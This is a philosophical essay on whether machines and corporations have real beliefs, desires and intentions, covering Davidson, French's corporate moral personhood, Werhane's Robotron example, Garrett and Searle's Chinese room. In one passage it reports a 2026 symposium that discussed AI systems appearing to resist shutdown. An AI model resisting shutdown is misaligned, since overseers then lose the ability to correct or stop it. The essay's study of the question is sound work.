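# Whether a machine that seems to have intentions acts from real beliefs and desires, and Werhane's objection

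## What it means to have an intention, a belief or a desire

People often explain what machines and organisations do by citing what they want and believe. They say, for example, that a chess program wants to trap the queen, or that a bank thinks interest rates will fall. Philosophers disagree about when such talk is literally true. This matters because beliefs, desires and intentions are what normally separate what a person does from what merely happens to them, and people earn praise and blame mostly for what they do.

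A warehouse might leave its restocking to a computer program. The program tracks the stock on each shelf, each supplier's price, and the time each delivery is due. It places an order when stock falls below a level its designers chose, and it switches suppliers when another becomes cheaper. If a delivery hasn't been scanned in by the time it is due, the program marks it late and orders extra stock from somewhere closer. After a few weeks, the staff talk about the program as they would about a colleague. They say that it wants full shelves, and that it placed an extra order this morning because it believes Tuesday's delivery is late.

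This way of talking is useful because anyone who hears it can guess what the program will do next. It also comes very easily to people. The *Agency* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1944 study by the psychologists Heider and Simmel as evidence that people attribute desires, beliefs and intentions even to animated objects that interact. So the staff's way of talking is weak evidence that the program has any of these.

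### Aboutness, intentions and acting intentionally

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, which is broader than doing things on purpose. A belief or a book can be about Paris, but Paris is not about anything. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, trace the word to a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and they list some ways in which aboutness differs from ordinary relations such as sitting next to someone. One is that a belief can be about something that does not exist. Similarly, if a supplier cancels an order and forgets to tell the warehouse, the warehouse's program still lists a delivery that will never come. Another is that the description matters. A manager may hope to sign a contract with the second supplier without hoping to sign one with a firm that is about to go bankrupt, even if the second supplier is that firm.

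Beliefs and desires are both about something, but they fail in different ways. A belief represents how things are, so the belief that the delivery is late is mistaken if the lorry is already at the dock. A desire for full shelves is unsatisfied, rather than mistaken, when the shelves are empty. In the program, the mark against Tuesday's delivery is the obvious candidate for a belief, and the target level for each shelf is the obvious candidate for a desire.

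An intention is a state of being set on doing something. It is one of many states that have intentionality, or aboutness. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, warns that the similarity between the words "intention" and "intentionality" persistently confuses people, and that intentions are no more essential to intentionality than beliefs are. Maps and fuel gauges are also about things, but they don't intend anything. So proving that the program's records are about deliveries would not show whether the program intends to restock.

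Intending also differs from wanting. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, in *Action*, describe someone who wants clean teeth and believes that this takes a trip to the dentist. The person can have both the desire and the belief for months, but won't go until they settle on going, which is what an intention adds.

Intention takes three forms. Suppose a clerk did the warehouse's ordering before the program arrived. On Monday she intends to phone a supplier on Friday, before she has done anything about it. On Friday she dials with the intention of getting a price. She also dials intentionally, rather than by accidentally leaning on the phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats the unity of these forms as the main problem in the field. Philosophers disagree about whether intention is a mental state that explains action or is better understood as already being on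 the way to doing something. The forms can also occur separately. Suppose a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. On the encyclopedia's account, he poisons the people inside intentionally, even though he neither wanted nor intended their deaths.

### Davidson's account of acting for a reason

The standard account of intentional action goes back to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, which he reprinted with some second thoughts in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). Davidson held that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what they are doing is an action of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, tastes, moral views and much else. Davidson called the attitude and the belief together the primary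 reason. The clerk, for example, favours anything that keeps the shelves full and believes that phoning the second supplier will do so.

A reason can explain an action under one description but not under another. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler, because he did not know he was doing that.

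A primary reason justifies the action in the thin sense that, from the agent's point of view, the action had something in its favor. Davidson's more contested claim was that the reason must also cause the action, because a person can have a reason for an action, and do it, but not for that reason. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum describe Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went only for the haircut. On Davidson's view, this is true because the desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused the trip and the desire for cream soda did not.

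Davidson was writing against philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, among them A. I. Melden. Melden argued that a cause must be logically separate from its effect, while a desire to signal a turn is not logically separate from intentionally signalling one. Davidson replied that this confuses events with descriptions of them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are two separate things. This reply convinced most of the field. Some philosophers still hold that an explanation of action cites a goal without citing a cause, and others explain intentional action by the special knowledge that agents have of what they are doing.

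Davidson himself found a problem with the causal account. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief would justify the movement, and they cause it, but he does not let go intentionally. The causing therefore has to happen in the right way, and philosophers have offered several accounts of what that is. One requires the agent's states to keep guiding the movement as it unfolds. Another requires the movement to be sensitive to new information, which the loosening of the climber's grip is not. Davidson came to doubt that anyone could give a full definition. In 1963 he had also thought that "the intention with which" someone acts does not name a state, but he later concluded that intending is a state in its own right,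 because a person can intend to do something without taking any step towards it. Later versions of the theory accordingly put an intention between the primary reason and the movement.

The warehouse program has at least the outline of all this, since its target and its record together produce an order that makes sense in light of them. According to the encyclopedia's entry on agency, the standard theory makes the capacity to act intentionally a matter of the right functional organisation, in which certain mental states cause the right movements in the right way. This definition doesn't specify a biological body, but it does require mental states. Davidson's 1963 account explains what beliefs and desires do in action and assumes that the agent has some. Someone who thinks, with Daniel Dennett, that reliable prediction is enough will see no great obstacle to calling the target level a desire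 and the late mark a belief. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states with the right content, and John Searle requires a conscious mind. The encyclopedia notes that Davidson held that only creatures with language have such attitudes, which would exclude dogs as well as stock programs.

### Original and derived intentionality

One difficulty is explaining where content comes from. The ink marks in a written sentence can be about Napoleon because people use them that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Original intentionality is aboutness that doesn't come from the aboutness of anything else, and a common view is that only minds have it.

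Dennett and Haugeland lay out the case that computers have only derived intentionality. An encyclopedia contains information only as a tool that people made for their own use. If a computer uses the encyclopedia's text to answer typed questions, naive users may take it for a person, but it is still a tool. The same seems to be true of a chess computer, even though it has internal states that represent the board and something like the goal of winning. They say this is more a persuasive theme than an argument.

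Their best example is a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, which we would naturally say means "quarter here". If the machine is moved to Panama, where a local coin has the same weight and size, the same state now means that the local coin is here, and an American quarter counts as a slug. Nothing inside the machine has changed. The same argument applies to the warehouse program. If another firm bought the software and used the late mark to pick out deliveries for inspection, the mark would no longer be about lateness, though the code would be identical.

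Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks a belief needs more than this. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none has made a mistake, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, and its reading means something only to the people who look at it. Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality, including people. The aboutness of a shopping list on paper is derived, and on Dennett's view whatever stores a memorised list in the brain has exactly the same standing as the ink. Dennett counts Davidson as an ally here, and Searle, Jerry Fodor and Saul Kripke among the opponents.

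Believing in original intentionality does not settle whether a machine can have real beliefs and desires. Many who believe in it also expect to explain it in other terms, such as what regularly causes an internal state or what biological function the state has. Whether a computer's internal states could qualify depends on which explanation is right.

If the program emails the manager "Tuesday's delivery is late," the sentence could be meaningful, and even true, without the program meaning anything by it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that the sentences chatbots produce have their ordinary meanings, and that saying so doesn't credit the chatbot with a mind or intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the sentences are meaningless because the systems behind chatbots lack even the unspoken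 intentions that tie a speaker's words to their established use. The two works differ on whether the sentences have meaning, but neither gives a reason to think that a machine that prints "I want full shelves" wants full shelves.

### Three inferences

Arguments about machines tend to slide from one conclusion to a stronger one, and there are three places where this happens.

One mistake is to assume that anything that seems to have intentions really has them. The warehouse program behaves as if it wanted full shelves, but it takes further argument to show that it wants anything, and how much is disputed. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a May 2026 symposium where philosophers and computer scientists discussed advanced AI systems that appear to resist being shut down. Some thought the behaviour might be a sign of emerging agency. Others answered that behaviour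 alone does not justify attributing real desires or intentions.

Having an intention is different from having an aim of one's own, so showing that a machine has intentions does not by itself show that its aims are its own. Philosophers call acting on one's own aims autonomy, while engineers use the word for a machine that works without supervision. The warehouse program is plainly autonomous in the engineers' sense, but even if it really intends to restock, its designers chose what it restocks and when. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre pressed this point at the symposium, where he distinguished pursuing one's own ends from pursuing ends that someone else has assigned. But the clerk's targets also came from someone else, her manager, and she still really intended to phone the supplier. Jeff Sebo, another speaker, warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whose aims owe a great deal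 to biology and upbringing.

The longest step is from having intentions to being free and morally responsible. A small child can hide a biscuit on purpose, with a clear desire and a true belief about where nobody will look. Yet Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, observes that on the usual philosophical conception young children are not moral agents, because a moral agent must be able to reason about right and wrong and to answer for what it does. Brey adds that responsibility is usually thought to require free will. Intention and freedom do seem to be connected. Davidson ended the 1963 paper with the phrase "free and intentional actions", as though the two came together, and later concluded that no one can define the freedom to act without bringing in intention. If so, intention is part of what freedom is, but it doesn't follow that every being with intentions is free.

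Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. Such an agent needs original intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own, which together amount to the relevant kind of free will. Language models lack them, Keshet concludes, and so are not responsible. If this is right, a machine without original intentionality is not responsible, but having it may not be enough, since the machine could still fail to take its actions as its own.

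A dispute about corporations clarified the question of what real intention requires. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions of its own. The business ethicist Patricia Werhane replied that behaviour can look intended without any real desires or beliefs behind it, and used a computer system as her example.

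## French's case for corporate intentions and Werhane's computer example

French opened his 1979 paper, "The Corporation as a Moral Person", with a *New York Times* column by Tom Wicker. Gulf Oil had run an advertisement blaming the energy crisis on every part of society, and Wicker responded by blaming Gulf. French asked what people mean when they blame a company. They might mean that certain executives behaved badly, or they might be speaking loosely, but French thought the company itself could also literally be to blame. He developed the idea in a 1984 book, *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*, which has one chapter on the corporation as a moral person and another on how corporations reach decisions.

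### French's argument

French begins by separating two uses of the word "responsible". It can simply identify what caused something, as when a burst pipe is responsible for a flood, or it can mean that someone has to answer for what happened. According to *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of teaching notes on the paper, French holds that nobody has to answer for an event unless they caused it by doing something intentionally. So a company that has to answer for something must have intentions that belong to it rather than to a particular executive.

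The company must also be a single thing that lasts. Garrett's *Unredistributable Corporate Moral Responsibility* (1989) reports French's argument that a corporation is distinct from its members because employees and managers can leave without making it a different corporation. This argument gives French only limited support, since a river also stays the same river while its water changes, but a company, unlike a river, has a way of making decisions.

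French calls this the corporate internal decision structure. It consists of an organisation chart, which shows who holds which post and who reports to whom, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. A decision counts as the company's partly because people reached it by the right procedure and partly because it fits the company's general policy. French also calls this policy the company's "basic belief", a phrase he takes from an executive. The teaching notes compare the chart to the pieces in chess and the rules to the moves each piece may make.

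Suppose the firm that owns the warehouse is deciding whether to replace its ordering clerk with the stock program. Department heads write reports, and three directors vote in favour. The chart gives these directors authority over staffing, and the rules count a majority vote at a board meeting as the firm's decision. If the same three people agreed to this over dinner, their agreement would not count as the firm's decision.

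French borrows Davidson's idea that one event can have several descriptions. He treats the directors raising their hands in the boardroom and the firm deciding to replace its clerk as two descriptions of the same event, and the decision structure entitles us to move from the first to the second. French also relies on Davidson's definition of agency. *Organizations and Agency* (Ouyang and Shiner, 1995) summarises this as the view that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under some description. For example, Hamlet stabs the figure behind a curtain, thinking it is the king, and kills Polonius. He didn't intend to kill Polonius, but he is the agent of the killing because he meant to stab the person behind the curtain.

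Besides a second description of its act, the firm needs a desire and a belief of its own to act for a reason. French finds both in its policy. When a corporation's act is consistent with its established policy, he writes, we can properly describe it as "caused by a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief". In the example, the desire would be the firm's policy of cutting labour costs, and the belief would be the finding, in its reports, that the program is cheaper than the clerk. On this view, the firm replaced the clerk to save money whatever the directors' private motives were, even if one disliked the clerk and another just wanted to go home.

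The last step in French's argument goes from intentions to moral personhood. Axeman (1990), in *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility*, explains that French distinguishes metaphysical, moral and legal persons. French sets legal persons aside and links the other two, so that any agent with intentions is a moral person. He concludes that we should treat corporations as "full-fledged moral persons", with whatever privileges, rights and duties such persons normally have.

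The inference from policy to desire looks weak by Davidson's own standard. Davidson argued that a reason must cause the action it explains, and an action's consistency with a policy doesn't show that the policy caused it. If the software company had bribed all three directors, their vote could fit the cost-cutting policy even though the policy had no influence on it. French could reply that the policy must influence the vote. But then nobody could tell whether the firm had acted for its own reasons from the policy manual alone, without looking at how the firm makes decisions.

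John Danley raised related problems in *Corporate Moral Agency* (1980), a reply to French subtitled "The Case for Anthropological Bigotry". Danley argued that official decision structures don't reflect how companies actually make decisions. A structure that did would no longer work as a standard for separating the corporation's acts from other acts by its staff. And if the standard includes the corporate charter, a corporation could never act illegally, presumably because an unlawful act would fall outside the charter and so would not be the corporation's.

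The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson objected in 1982 that, without employees and shareholders, a company's rules are just items on pieces of paper, which can't tell us what they intend any more than the rules of a game can. Ouyang and Shiner think this objection misunderstands French's account. They read French as defining corporate intention very thinly, in terms of which sentences about the corporation are true. If the firm's structure and policies make it true that the firm replaced the clerk on purpose, then the firm had the intention, and nothing further has to be going on inside it. This reading makes it much easier to accept that corporations have intentions, but harder to see why having them should be enough for moral personhood.

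### A company run by computers

Werhane's computer example comes from her 1985 book *Persons, Rights and Corporations*. Ouyang and Shiner report that she imagines a company called Robotron, run only by robots and computers. Robotron has everything French requires of a decision structure, and it is an intentional system, but Werhane denies that it is a moral agent or a moral person. She thinks intentionality may be necessary for moral personhood, but that French was wrong to treat it as sufficient.

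In Dennett's usage, an intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who calls Robotron an intentional system can therefore leave open whether it really believes or wants anything. Werhane has also applied the term to ordinary firms, and she puts the word "intentions" in quotation marks when she writes about theirs. So although Robotron is in the first place a counterexample about moral standing, it also supports an objection about minds:

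1. Robotron has a decision structure of the kind French describes, and it behaves as if it acted for reasons.
2. A company could have such a structure, and behave in this way, without really believing or wanting anything.
3. French's evidence that ordinary corporations have beliefs and desires is that they have such a structure and behave in this way.
4. So French has not shown that ordinary corporations really have beliefs and desires.

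On this weak reading of the objection, corporations, and even Robotron, may have beliefs and desires. On the strong reading, neither Robotron nor ordinary corporations have any.

If French meant "belief" and "desire" in their ordinary sense, the weak reading is enough to defeat his argument. He was trying to establish that corporations have intentions, so a critic only has to show that his premises could be true while his conclusion is false. The objection works even though Robotron is imaginary and we don't know what, if anything, goes on inside it.

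The strong reading also needs an account of what beliefs and desires require, and a reason to think that Robotron's computers don't meet the requirement. The example supplies neither. Michael Keeley, another critic of French, made this general kind of argument about organisations in 1981. He distinguished the goals people have for an organisation, the organisation's own goals, and the consequences of what its members jointly do. We can identify the first by observing the participants and the last by observing behaviour, but Keeley argued that we have no way to identify the organisation's own goals. Even if he is right, it takes a further argument to show that an organisation has no goals of its own.

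Second, a defender of the strong reading has to explain why ordinary corporations are like Robotron even though, unlike Robotron, they are full of people with beliefs and desires. Someone could agree that Robotron wants nothing and still think that the thoughts of directors and department heads, organised in the right way, amount to what the firm thinks. Garrett holds a similar view. In his account, members of a corporation adjust their intentions and plans to one another's, and the result is more like human intentionality than like the blind workings of a market.

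French could avoid the weak reading by accepting the thin definition of intention, on which the corporation and Robotron both have intentions as long as the right sentences about them are true. But then he would face the other objection, since Robotron would have intentions without, it seems, being a moral person. Ouyang and Shiner say that this doesn't undermine French's position, because he never offered thin intention as sufficient for moral personhood. That is hard to reconcile with another note, where they report that French ends the paper by claiming that Davidson's kind of agency is both necessary and sufficient for moral personhood. Axeman also reads French as treating intentional agency as sufficient. If that is French's view, one clear case of something that has thin intentions but isn't a moral person refutes it.

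So French needs either evidence about what goes on inside corporations or an argument that thin intentions are enough to make something a moral person. The decision structure alone doesn't give him either.

### The chess computer and the cat

Danley and Donaldson also compared corporations with machines, but they were making different points from Werhane's.

Danley argues that French changed the meaning of "intend" while claiming to use it in the same sense as his opponents. According to Danley, a corporation intends in a very different sense from a biological person, and this new sense could lead us to say that plants, animals and machines, such as chess computers, have intentions too. He expects readers to find this result absurd, so his argument will not persuade anyone who is willing to say that chess computers have intentions. He also proposes his own machine model, in which a corporation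 is more like a machine than an organism because people invent, design, modify and operate it, and a few of them often control it for their own benefit. He concludes that our concern should be with the operators and designers.

In 1982, Donaldson gave the examples of a cat crouching to catch a mouse and a computer alphabetizing a list of names. Donaldson granted that both behave intentionally but pointed out that we don't regard either as a moral agent. The cat is the stronger example, because most people think that cats really do want to catch mice. If a cat can have a real desire without being a moral agent, then Donaldson can reject French's last step without taking a view on the minds of machines. Donaldson (2019) still maintains that not everything that acts is a moral agent, and again gives machines as an example, this time including sophisticated robots.

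Robotron has one advantage over these other examples. French could say that a cat or a chess computer doesn't meet his conditions because it has no organisation chart or corporate policy, but Werhane stipulates that Robotron meets them. However, it's less clear what to think about Robotron. It's easy to agree that a program for sorting names isn't to blame for anything, while a company of machines that sets policies, weighs reports and changes its plans might strike some people as a much better candidate for blame.

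### Responsible without being a person

One might infer from this that corporations can't be morally responsible for anything, and Werhane's early view was close to that. In a paper she read at the University of Dayton in 1979, she argued that the structure of corporations makes it philosophically inappropriate to hold them morally accountable. By 1985 she had come to think they are moral agents of a secondary kind.

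The idea depends on a distinction between primary and secondary actions. When a manager signs a contract, she performs a primary action. Because she signs on behalf of the firm, we can also say that the firm signed, which is a secondary action, although the firm doesn't literally do anything. Garrett notes that Werhane describes corporations as fictions and thinks we attribute "action" to them by convention, because of what people in recognised roles do. But Werhane still holds that a corporation can be responsible for something when no individual in it is to blame.

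Her main example is the telephone company AT&T, which discriminated against women and minorities before 1973. Garrett describes some of the evidence. Managers relied on stereotypes that kept them from considering women for management. The company advertised its low-paid operator and service representative jobs only under "Help Wanted - Women", and its recruiting brochures referred to these workers only as female. It steered male applicants towards better-paid jobs that more often led to management.

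The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission documented all this in a 300-page report, backed by 5,000 pages of statistics and 25,000 pages of documents. AT&T never admitted that it had discriminated, but with a government suit pending, it paid $15 million to 15,000 people who had "possibly" suffered, an average of $1,000 each, and agreed to an affirmative action programme.

Werhane argued that a policy like this can emerge without anyone having much influence on it. A proposal passes from one committee or manager to the next. Thousands of people may contribute over the years, each inheriting earlier decisions and changing little. Werhane concluded that an immoral corporate "action" could be the result of "a series of blameless primary actions".

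French might say that AT&T itself intended to keep women out of management, since this was its policy. Werhane can explain the same pattern without crediting AT&T with a mind. But she has to accept that there can be moral responsibility even when no person or corporation intended the wrong.

In 2015 Werhane restated her position while defending the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out companies' responsibility to respect human rights. She describes firms as intentional systems whose "intentions" are outcomes of what human agents intend and do. A corporation's agents make all its decisions on its behalf. She compares the corporation to something that moves only when others pull its strings, even when its mission, goals and culture seem to pull them. A company can't take moral considerations into account unless the people in it do, and even then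 it may fail to respond.

French calls corporations "noneliminatable" subjects of responsibility. Werhane says that corporations are eliminable, and she reserves a very similar term for human beings, whose moral agency nobody can take away, even by locking them up. She also objects that full personhood would give corporations too much power. On her view, moral agency brings rights with it, so secondary agents have secondary rights, which should never exceed those of individuals. The worry about power may be a good reason not to give corporations the rights of persons, but it isn't evidence about whether they have beliefs and desires.

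The fact that a corporation's intentions result from human ones doesn't show that they aren't real, just as a cake is real even though it results from what a baker does. Werhane's better argument is that a corporation can't act independently of the people who act for it. But this argument fits ordinary companies more easily than Robotron, which has no human staff to act for it. To extend the argument to Robotron, she would have to count its designers as the people who act for it, and it is a further question whether designers relate to a machine as employees relate to a company.

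### Garrett's criticism and Werhane's reply

Garrett agrees with Werhane that corporations are moral agents only in a secondary sense, but he denies that a corporation can bear any responsibility that we couldn't, even in principle, trace to individuals. French and Werhane had both argued that it can. French used the case of a DC-10 airliner that crashed near Paris in March 1974 because of defective doors. Three inspectors' stamps in the records of the manufacturer, McDonnell-Douglas, falsely certified that workers had modified the doors. French blamed the crash more on the company's lax inspection procedures than on the inspectors, and concluded that the individuals' responsibilities did not "add up to" the responsibility for the crash.

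Garrett responds by looking more closely at what the individuals did. Two of the inspectors denied in depositions that they had used their stamps to certify the doors. Garrett argues that either inspectors lied or their superiors approved the plane without checking. The company had sold the plane to Turkish Airlines, which insisted on having it in service within twelve weeks, although introducing a wide-bodied jet normally took about two years. Someone agreed to that deadline, and managers had established the lax procedures and passed them on.

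Garrett treats AT&T in the same way. The later managers didn't start the discrimination, but they continued it as its injustice became more obvious. The civil rights movement should have troubled their consciences well before 1973. Garrett thinks these managers suffered from akrasia, Aristotle's term for acting against one's own better judgement. They knew they ought to object, but they valued their comfortable positions and the respect of their colleagues. When everyone in a group shares a weakness and the excuses for it, each person hardly notices it, and together they can do a great deal of harm.

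This story is plausible, and it explains how people who aren't especially wicked can produce something terrible. But Garrett offers no testimony from AT&T's managers to support it, and says only that this "undoubtedly" happened. Many of the managers may also never have seen anything wrong. Garrett could still blame them for that, but not for acting against their better judgement.

Werhane replied in 1988, as the official commentator on an earlier version of Garrett's paper. She said that moral responsibility belongs to the individuals who create and carry out corporate policies, and also to "the policies and practices themselves". On her account, people created a new bearer of responsibility when they created corporations, without reducing what individuals are responsible for. She added that we can't always trace a policy to the people who developed it, and that if we punish only individuals,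 the policy will continue without them.

Garrett answers that policies shape what people do much as virtues and vices do. We blame a cruel person, not the cruelty, for a cruel act. He also thinks that the difficulty of tracing a policy to its authors is only practical, and doesn't show that the policy had no authors or that they were innocent.

Garrett seems to have the stronger argument. A bad policy may well outlive the punishment of the people who ran it, which is a good reason to make the company change the policy but doesn't show that a policy can be guilty. However, Werhane claimed only that blameless actions could add up to a corporate wrong. Garrett's arguments make AT&T a poor example of this, but they don't show that it could never happen, and his own verdict on each attempt to establish the thesis is "not proven".

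### Does the example assume what it should prove?

Ouyang and Shiner accuse Werhane of begging the question. She argues that an intentional system made up of human beings is not thereby a moral person, because a corporation's responsibility comes from the people in it, who plainly have the kind of intentionality that responsibility needs. But French was trying to show that moral personhood comes from Davidson's kind of agency. Ouyang and Shiner object that Werhane assumes a different source without addressing his argument.

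Werhane's Robotron example is open to a similar complaint, because it requires us to agree that Robotron is not a moral agent. A determined follower of French could reply that Robotron is one because it meets all the conditions, and that only a prejudice in favour of flesh and blood makes us think otherwise.

This reply isn't decisive. A counterexample doesn't beg the question just because the other side would have to reject it, and if most people find it obvious that Robotron can't be guilty of anything, French owes them an explanation. But if they find it obvious because they already assume that computers have no real beliefs or desires, Robotron only illustrates that assumption and gives us no reason to accept it.

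This complaint has less force against the weak reading, which says only that something could have the structure and the behaviour without the beliefs and desires. Even this is controversial, because if Dennett is right that being reliably predictable in terms of beliefs and desires is enough for having them, premise 2 is false. A Robotron that behaves as Werhane describes would then believe and want things in the only sense there is. William Weaver later used Dennett's ideas to defend French.

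French's argument could also beg the question. Ken Hanly suggested to Ouyang and Shiner that French may have meant that responsibility presupposes full intentionality. Ouyang and Shiner reply that anyone who credits corporations with that kind of responsibility, and then infers that they have full intentions, has assumed the conclusion. Each side therefore needs an independent account of what real intentions require. Manuel Velasquez offered one. He held that real intentions need a conscious mind, so corporations have intentions only in an "as if" sense.

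## The view that real intentions need a conscious mind

Velasquez took the phrase "as if" from the American philosopher John Searle. Searle thought people often confuse having a mental state with behaving as though one had it, and that they are especially tempted to do this with computers. If he was right, Robotron could want nothing and still behave exactly like a company that wants things.

### The thirsty lawn

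In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three remarks about thirst. Someone who has had nothing to drink all day says "I am thirsty", which is literally true because the speaker has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. Someone else says that a lawn is thirsty because it has had no water for a week. The lawn is in a state in which a person would be thirsty, but it doesn't want anything. A teacher explains that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty". This is also literally true, but only because French speakers use the sentence that way.

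The thirsty person has what Searle calls intrinsic intentionality, which is roughly what other philosophers call original intentionality. The French sentence has derived intentionality. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, which Searle insists isn't a kind of intentionality. The warehouse program has both derived and as-if intentionality. Its late mark really means that a delivery is late, because the designers and staff use it to mean that. But when the staff say that the program wants full shelves, Searle would say they are talking about it as gardeners talk about lawns. He sees no harm in this as long as nobody takes it literally.

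Searle argues that anyone who rejects the distinction will have to say that everything has a mind. Everything in nature behaves with some regularity, so we can describe anything as if it had a goal. On that view, a falling stone would want to reach the centre of the earth. This shows that we need a line somewhere between stones and people, but not that consciousness is where to draw it. Someone could instead exclude the stone because we can predict its fall perfectly well from physics and talk about its wishes adds nothing, while talk about what a chess program wants does seem to add something.

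Searle also argues that behaviour can't show whether a machine is conscious. Imagine that engineers build conscious robots for a production line because unconscious ones do the delicate work badly. The new robots do the job well but are miserable, so the engineers try to replace them with unconscious robots that have exactly the same abilities. Searle thinks this project is coherent. If it is, two robots could behave identically even though only one of them was conscious.

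Many people will share this intuition, but it is about consciousness. It doesn't by itself show that the replacement robots have no beliefs or desires, since someone could hold that they still want to finish the job but feel nothing about it.

### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), is about understanding. He discussed programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although that isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story.

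Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room while people outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing. He has rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back, and he can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain a story, some background information and questions about the story, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese, whereas he does understand stories given to him in English. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

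According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and do the work in his head, outside the room. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer is less decisive than it sounds, because a person can lack a property that something inside them has. A heart can weigh 300 grams even though the person doesn't. So a defender of the systems reply could say that the man now has a second system in his head, which understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replies that this supposed second system knows only that one squiggle follows another, while the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He adds that the only reason to believe the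 second system understands is that it gives the right answers, and that the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough. That's fair, but Searle also assumes what he needs to prove when he says how little the second system knows. The example does show that his opponents need some reason, other than the right answers, to think the symbols mean anything to the system.

The robot reply tries to connect a computer's symbols to the things they stand for. Suppose the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and moving arms, so that its symbols have some connection with hamburgers. The warehouse program might similarly receive its data from scanners at the loading dock and send its orders to forklifts. Searle answers that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself. He then imagines taking the computer's place inside the robot. Some of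 the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states.

The man's ignorance is weaker evidence here than in the original example. If an internal state can be about hamburgers because hamburgers regularly cause it, it doesn't matter whether the man knows where the symbols come from. A person can see even though no single cell in their visual system knows that it is carrying signals from the eyes.

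Understanding a language is also different from having beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a sophisticated robot might have the beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding any human language. So the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't by itself show that a warehouse robot can't want to reach the charger. To show that, Searle needs his more general claim that a computer's symbols have no meaning except in the minds of the people who program and use it.

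Searle thinks that a machine could have a mind, though he is sometimes read as denying this. He says that brains are machines and that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, perhaps with a different chemistry. He denies only that a machine could think just by running the right program. He also admits that, if a robot behaved like a human being over a wide enough range, it would be rational to credit it with intentionality until we learned how it worked. So he accepts that seeming to have intentions is evidence of having them, but thinks we should give up the conclusion once we find that a formal program explains the behaviour.

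### Analogy and decree

Velasquez argued in 1983 that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. The corporation carries out their intentions and helps to shape them, but has none of its own. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes how Velasquez sharpened this objection in 2003 by distinguishing intrinsic from as-if intentionality. On this view, a person's intentionality is intrinsic because their beliefs and intentions are in a conscious mind. A collection of people has no such mind, so Velasquez thought we must be doing one of two other things when we ascribe intentions to it.

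Sometimes we describe the warehouse firm by analogy. If a newspaper reports that the firm wants to ruin a competitor, this may mean that it is cutting its prices as a person with that aim would. At other times we prescribe how people should treat the firm. If a court finds that the firm deliberately overcharged its customers, the firm counts in law as having intended to do so, even though the court hasn't discovered a mind in it. The law may treat the firm this way because customers would otherwise have nobody to sue.

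Velasquez can therefore accept much of what French says about companies. The firm's policies may make it natural to say that it replaced its clerk to save money, and the rules for board meetings may settle when we should talk this way, but neither makes the statement literally true. A legal system could decide to treat a machine in the same way. Fourie proposes separating legal from moral agency partly so that people can consider whether an AI system might be a legal agent without assuming it is a moral one.

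But analogy and decree are the only options for companies if and only if real intentions need a conscious mind. The philosopher Christian List rejects that requirement. He thinks firms and states are literally agents, because we can't make sense of their behaviour unless we understand them as pursuing goals. List can agree that firms aren't conscious, so Velasquez needs an argument that something without consciousness can't have intentions.

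### Baker on thinking "I"

In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Lynne Rudder Baker (1981) argues for a related requirement, a first-person perspective. She claims that machines aren't agents because an agent must be able to form intentions, which takes a first-person perspective, and machines don't have one. For the sake of argument, she grants that computers have thoughts, in the weak sense of internal states with content. So on her view, a machine could have something like beliefs and still be unable to intend anything.

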